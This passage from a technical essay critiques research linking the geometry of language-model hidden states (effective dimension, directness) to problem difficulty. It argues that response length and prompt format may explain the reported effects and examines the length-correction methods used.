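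If response lengths were similar in the two studies, the 7B model's hard responses were about 127% longer than its easy ones, while their $d_{0.95}$ was 83% higher. In the 1.5B model, length would have increased by 203% and $d_{0.95}$ by 63%, although the cap would have reduced the length figure. Length increased by more than dimension in both models, so a length effect could be large enough to explain the gap in dimension.

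The responses also probably didn't fill every direction that their length allowed. Independent hidden states with equal variance in every direction would give a $d_{0.95}$ of more than 300 for 342 tokens, about twice the 155 that the 7B model averaged on easy problems. Length can still affect the count, because extra tokens can reveal more of a long tail of weak directions well before the count reaches its maximum for that length.

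Masoomi and colleagues found that effective dimension separates easy from hard problems with AUROCs of 0.91, 0.93 and 0.95 after 20% of a response, almost as well as after the full response. This doesn't establish that the model registers difficulty early, before the difference in length has built up, because they define the 20% relative to each response's final length. With the lengths from *When2Think*, the first fifth of an average 7B response contains 68 tokens on an easy problem and 155 on a hard one. Taking the same fraction of every response preserves the ratio between their lengths, so a length effect could be just as visible at 20% as at 100%. Using this test during generation would also require knowing the final length in advance.

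The researchers tested only the correctness predictor with a fixed number of tokens. Using the first 64 tokens of each response, it reached 0.88, 0.80 and 0.84, which shows that position and speed carry some information about correctness independent of response length. The result does not transfer to $d_{0.95}$, which depends much more directly on the number of tokens.

Showing that the shape of a trajectory reveals difficulty requires a difference between responses of equal length. One could object to correcting for length, because a hard problem needs more steps, and if those steps take the model through new directions, a longer response may be part of how difficulty raises the dimension. But without the correction, $d_{0.95}$ might add no information about difficulty beyond a token count, which is far easier to obtain than hidden states. For the same reason, *Reasoning Models Don't Just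 Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) treats a correction for length as necessary in this kind of research.

Comparing the three responses to each problem is one way to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, because the problem stays the same while the length can vary a great deal. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a level-5 number theory problem that Qwen3-8B solved in 1,478 tokens on one attempt, got wrong in 3,032 on another, and had not finished after 4,096 on a third. If longer responses to the same problem also have a higher $d_{0.95}$, the problem's difficulty cannot explain the increase.

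A simpler test would compare easy and hard problems using the first 200 tokens of each response. From the smallest model to the largest, 242, 243 and 252 of the 258 responses were at least that long, so almost none would be left out. The fixed-token correctness test already produced the hidden states needed. If hard problems still had a higher $d_{0.95}$, the number of tokens could not be the cause. If the gap disappeared, difficulty might still affect the later parts of a solution, but the published gaps of 52 to 129 dimensions would no longer be evidence of such an effect.

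## Response length and prompt format as other explanations

Masoomi and colleagues found a higher effective dimension on harder problems, but they did not adjust for response length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo tested how much of the link between difficulty and several measures of the hidden-state trajectory, including TwoNN and PCA90, remains after adjusting for length. Most of the link between PCA90 and difficulty disappeared.

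### Six pairs of models on 1,500 problems

The researchers used 500 competitive programming problems from the website Codeforces, 500 maths problems from MATH, and 500 logic puzzles from SATBench. The puzzles are disguised Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems, which ask whether some choice of true and false values can meet every condition in a list. The lists had 4 to 45 conditions.

Each of the six pairs of models consists of a reasoning model, trained to write long chains of thought, and a baseline, which is an ordinary instruction-tuned model from the same family. Four of the reasoning models are DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, and the other two are Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning. Two pairs share a baseline, so there are eleven models. One of the baselines is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the largest model that Masoomi and colleagues tested.

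Instead of sorting problems into easy and hard, Gjølbye and colleagues placed them on a continuous scale. They collected repeated attempts by 32 models and fitted a Rasch model, a standard tool for exam scores. It gives each language model an ability $\theta_j$ and each problem a difficulty $b_i$, with

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}}.$$

On this scale, a model whose ability equals a problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and a model one unit above has a 73% chance. The scale's rank correlation with existing difficulty labels was 0.55 for Codeforces ratings, 0.56 for the number of conditions in a puzzle, and only 0.42 for the MATH levels that Masoomi and colleagues used.

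Each model wrote at least five responses per problem, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The researchers recorded hidden states at five layers, once every ten tokens, and kept only those from the reasoning before the answer. They counted the text between the thinking markers as reasoning for a reasoning model, and everything before the first code block, boxed answer or verdict for a baseline.

Taking every tenth token makes neighbouring points less alike. If consecutive hidden states had a correlation of 0.9 that faded as it does in the walk with memory, states ten tokens apart would have a correlation of about 0.35. But sampling this way also lowers the highest dimension a linear count can give, since a 1,000-token response supplies only about 100 points.

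### Directness, before and after the correction

Gjølbye and colleagues explain their correction mainly through a measure called directness, the distance between the first and last hidden states divided by the length of the path between them:

$$D = \frac{\lVert h_T - h_0 \rVert}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - h_{t-1} \rVert}.$$

A straight path has a directness of 1. Paths with more steps tend to have lower directness, whatever the model is doing. In a free random walk of $T$ steps, the net distance grows as $\sqrt{T}$ while the path length grows as $T$, so directness is about $1/\sqrt{T}$. If the hidden states were independent points in a space with thousands of dimensions, every pair would be about equally far apart, and directness would be about $1/T$.

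To remove this effect, the researchers averaged directness over each model's responses to a problem. For each model and layer, they then fitted a line that predicts the average from the logarithm of the mean response length $N$:

$$D_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log N_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

The residual $\varepsilon_i$ is positive if the responses to problem $i$ were more direct than the line predicts for their length. The corrected result is the rank correlation between the residuals and difficulty. For the main figures, the researchers took each model's median over the five layers.

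For the reasoning models on Codeforces, correcting for length changed the median correlation between directness and difficulty from −0.73 to +0.41. Trajectories on hard problems were less direct overall, but more direct than their length would predict.

| Domain | Corrected median, reasoning models | Corrected median, baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Code | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Maths | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| SAT | +0.26 | +0.24 |

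Gjølbye and colleagues describe a reversal in all three domains. This description fits the results for reasoning models in code and for both groups on SAT, but the baselines' corrected median is near zero in code and negative in maths. The code result for reasoning models held at all five layers. It was similar among correct responses (+0.40) but weaker among incorrect ones (+0.10).

Directness and dimension measure different properties of a trajectory. If a trajectory moved steadily along one direction while wobbling in five hundred others, removing the wobble would raise its directness and lower its effective dimension. But a smooth curve that returns to its starting point has a directness of zero even though its intrinsic dimension is only one. The reversal therefore doesn't show what would happen to TwoNN or PCA90.

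### TwoNN and PCA90 after the correction

For these two measures, the researchers used the same regression on $\log N$ and the same difficulty scale. The table gives the median correlation with difficulty in each group.

| Domain and models | TwoNN, raw | TwoNN, corrected | PCA90, raw | PCA90, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, reasoning | −0.41 | +0.03 | +0.65 | +0.18 |
| Code, baseline | −0.01 | +0.07 | +0.24 | −0.03 |
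| SAT, reasoning | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.58 | 0.00 |
| SAT, baseline | +0.09 | +0.17 | +0.07 | −0.26 |

In the raw results, PCA90 went up and TwoNN went down when reasoning models worked on harder programming problems. The choice of estimator therefore determines whether the same hidden states appear to occupy more or fewer dimensions as problems get harder.

After the correction, both trends mostly disappear. With 500 problems, chance can easily move a single model's correlation by 0.09 in either direction, so values such as +0.03 or +0.07 would be compatible with no link. The +0.18 for PCA90 in code and the −0.26 for the baselines on SAT would be too large to attribute to chance in a single model. But they have opposite signs, so they do not support a general rule that harder problems occupy more linear dimensions.

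The maths results matter most for Masoomi and colleagues' claim, but they are the least clear. Gjølbye and colleagues plot both measures for each model on MATH, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but describe the results only as mixed in both groups and give no medians. They also report correlations rather than the dimensions themselves, so their results cannot show whether a typical response occupies ten dimensions or two hundred.

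PCA90 rises with response length, as expected, but TwoNN falls, which is harder to explain because extra points should raise the estimate. Repetition might be responsible, since a model that writes thousands of tokens has more chances to reuse a phrase, which can leave near-copies among its hidden states. The researchers excluded exact duplicates but did not discard the largest distance ratios, so near-copies could still lower TwoNN.

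### Reasoning models against their baselines

After the correction, the link between PCA90 and difficulty was more positive in the reasoning models than in the baselines, by 0.21 in code and 0.26 on SAT. For TwoNN, the link was slightly weaker in the reasoning models, by 0.04 in code and 0.06 on SAT. For directness, the gap was 0.45 in code and almost zero on SAT. If reasoning training changes how trajectories vary with difficulty, the three measures give conflicting evidence about where the change occurs.

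The reasoning models were also better at the code task than the baselines, so the comparison confounds model type with ability. Each reasoning model solved between 257 and 362 of the 500 programming problems at least once, while the baselines solved between 52 and 183. A problem that is hard for one model may be far beyond another, and when problems are far beyond a model, the harder ones need not produce longer or more varied reasoning. In maths, where the Qwen baselines were about as able as their reasoning partners, the two groups also had more similar directness results. However, the baselines' correlation between directness and difficulty in code stayed weak (−0.11) when the researchers kept only correct responses, which is evidence against this explanation.

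The two groups also contribute different kinds of text. In a typical Codeforces response from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the code starts 38% of the way through, and the trajectory ends there. In a typical QwQ-32B response, the thinking takes up 97% of the text and may include draft code. When Gjølbye and colleagues moved the cut-off, the directness correlations changed by an average of 0.01 in the reasoning models and 0.09 in the baselines, where the largest change was 0.22. They do not report this check for TwoNN or PCA90.

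They also looked for the source of the directness result. Simple classifiers could partly recover a problem's difficulty from the hidden states of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, so the researchers removed the directions the classifiers used. After three rounds of removal in code, linear methods could recover almost no difficulty information, yet the corrected correlation stayed at 0.48. They conclude that the linear encoding of difficulty does not drive the geometry. However, removing a handful of directions from a 3,584-dimensional space barely changes the distances between points unless those directions hold a lot of variance, so the directness result would probably have remained anyway.

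Other work gives some reason to expect only modest differences between the two types of model. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), Sun, Dong and colleagues found that the steps of a maths solution occupy distinct subspaces, and that base models already have this structure. Reasoning training mainly made hidden states move sooner towards the subspaces associated with finishing. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) describes a larger difference. In a reasoning model, hidden states changed more during correct responses than during incorrect ones, and this contrast was much weaker in a non-reasoning baseline. It was also weaker on subjects that depend mostly on knowledge.

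### Matching responses by length

A regression removes only the kind of length effect it assumes. The main correction assumes that directness is linear in $\log N$. The researchers also tried three alternatives: a linear fit in $N^{-1/2}$, a linear fit of $\log D$ against $\log N$, and matching, which compares only problems whose responses have similar lengths.

For directness, the corrected correlations under the first two methods agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The main correction's results had almost no rank correlation with the log-log version's (−0.003) and a negative one with matching's (−0.62). Reasoning models reportedly still differed from their baselines under all four methods, though by varying amounts.

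We can reproduce part of this disagreement with trajectories in which difficulty has no effect. Suppose the sampled hidden states are independent, so that directness is exactly $1/T$. The table gives directness and residuals, in thousandths, for three responses of different lengths.

| Tokens | Sampled steps | Directness | Residual, $\log N$ | Residual, $N^{-1/2}$ | Residual, log-log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
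| 1,000 | 100 | 10.0 | +0.9 | +0.3 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 2.5 | −1.9 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 16,000 | 1,600 | 0.6 | +0.9 | +0.5 | 0 |

The first two corrections leave the same false pattern, in which the longest response looks more direct than expected and the middle one less direct. The log-log correction leaves no pattern. If most of the easier problems had medium-length responses and the hardest had the longest, the first two corrections would both make the hard problems' trajectories look unusually direct.

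We don't know whether this happened in the real data. Gjølbye and colleagues checked the Codeforces residuals for directness, TwoNN and PCA90 and found little remaining rank correlation with length. That is reassuring, but rank correlation detects steady rises and falls, so it can also be near zero for a U-shaped pattern like the one in the table.

Their other main measure, curvature variability, describes how unevenly a trajectory bends. They call it the more stable of the two because the ranking of models by its results changes less across corrections. But for reasoning models in code, its median correlation with difficulty was −0.50, −0.46, −0.25 and −0.02 under the four methods. If the values are listed in the same order as the methods, the correlation nearly disappears when responses are matched by length. Matching can weaken a real effect, because responses of similar length tend to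 come from problems of similar difficulty. But the residuals from the main regression were still moderately correlated with length, so some of the −0.50 probably came from length.

For TwoNN and PCA90, the researchers report only the regression on $\log N$. If PCA90 grew in direct proportion to length, its plot against $\log N$ would curve upwards, and the longest responses would sit above the fitted line. In that case, the remaining +0.18 in code could be an uncorrected effect of length. Comparing responses of equal length would be a good test, since it makes no assumption about the shape of the curve.

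### When the correction removes a real effect

Regressing out length can also remove a real link between difficulty and dimension. If every new idea in a solution took 100 tokens and moved the hidden states in five new directions, a problem that needed four ideas would give 400 tokens and 20 directions, and one that needed sixteen would give 1,600 tokens and 80 directions. Length would predict dimension perfectly, so a regression that fit this relationship would leave no link with difficulty, even though the harder problem required more directions.

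The loss can be large even when length has no influence on dimension. For ordinary linear correlations, the corrected value is

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xb} - r_{xN}\, r_{bN}}{\sqrt{1 - r_{xN}^2}},$$

where $x$ is the dimension, $b$ the difficulty and $N$ stands for log length. Start with the raw correlation of 0.65 that Gjølbye and colleagues found for PCA90 in code. Suppose that difficulty affects both dimension and length but that length does not affect dimension. Then $r_{xN}$ is simply $0.65 \times r_{bN}$, and the corrected value depends on how closely length follows difficulty.

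| Correlation of difficulty with log length | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 |

If dimension depended only on length, the corrected value would be zero in every row. The reported 0.18 is below the values in the first three rows and above the value in the last. The fall from 0.65 to 0.18 alone therefore doesn't show that length caused most of the raw link. We would also need to know how closely length follows difficulty in these responses, and how closely PCA90 follows length.

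Response length and difficulty seem only moderately correlated on MATH-500, where *Belief-Trajectory Energy* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.51. The paper introduces a different score, computed from hidden states, and finds that controlling for response length greatly weakens the link between that score and difficulty but does not always remove it. The remaining link was clearest for hidden states from a Llama model and from OpenMath2.

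The problem also affects non-reasoning models. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested how well response length alone distinguishes correct from incorrect answers on MATH-500. The average AUROC was 0.87 for reasoning models and 0.88 for the others. The paper contrasts open-ended maths problems, which produce a wide range of lengths, with multiple-choice benchmarks on which length barely varies. A test of dimension on such multiple-choice questions would need much less correction for length.

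The repeated attempts at each problem (30 in code for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B) could give a better estimate of the effect of length. Gjølbye and colleagues average them before fitting the line, so the slope combines the effect of length on the measure with other differences between easy and hard problems. A slope estimated only from differences between attempts at the same problem would exclude those other differences, and one could then subtract the estimated effect of length from the comparison between problems. They have published the hidden states and their code, so others could do this for PCA90 without running the models again.

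Even this slope may not come from length alone. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) reports that a model's longer responses in ordinary samples tend to be its harder and more error-prone attempts. For Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.25 in such samples, but the correlation was about zero when the responses compared followed the same plan in more or fewer words. Measuring PCA90 on pairs of such responses would show how many dimensions extra words add when the reasoning stays the same.

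### Does the format of the prompt matter?

Differences between datasets raise a similar problem even before a model starts to write. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three datasets, with thinking mode off. They used LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI, which asks for the better explanation of two observations, for abduction. For the questions the model answered correctly, they used TwoNN to estimate the dimension of the hidden states at the last prompt token, at layer 32 of 40. The estimates were 20.6 for deduction, 28.5 for induction and 33.6 for abduction. A simple classifier could also tell the three groups apart perfectly, but its accuracy fell to chance after they used regression to remove the dataset's identity, the number of answer options and the response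 length from the hidden states. They conclude that format explains the whole separation, including the differences in dimension.

That conclusion goes too far for the dimension estimates. Sahoo and colleagues did not repeat TwoNN after the regression, and doing so would probably have changed little. All the questions in one dataset share the same dataset identity and number of options, so removing these features shifts all their activations equally and leaves the distances between them unchanged. Removing response length affects only one direction. The classifier was almost bound to fail after the regression because each type of reasoning came from exactly one dataset, so removing dataset identity also removed the average difference between the types. The researchers acknowledge that their regression may have removed real signal along with format.

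Format could still explain the different dimensions. The datasets differ in vocabulary, subject matter and whether a passage comes before the question. They also differ in the number of options, but that is not the whole explanation, since LogiQA and ARC-Challenge both offer four and their estimates differ by about eight. The gap between induction and abduction may be partly chance, because with about 230 questions in each group, each estimate has a standard error of around two. To separate the effects of format and reasoning, one would have to write the same questions in several formats, or write questions that require different kinds of reasoning in one format, and estimate the dimension of each set.
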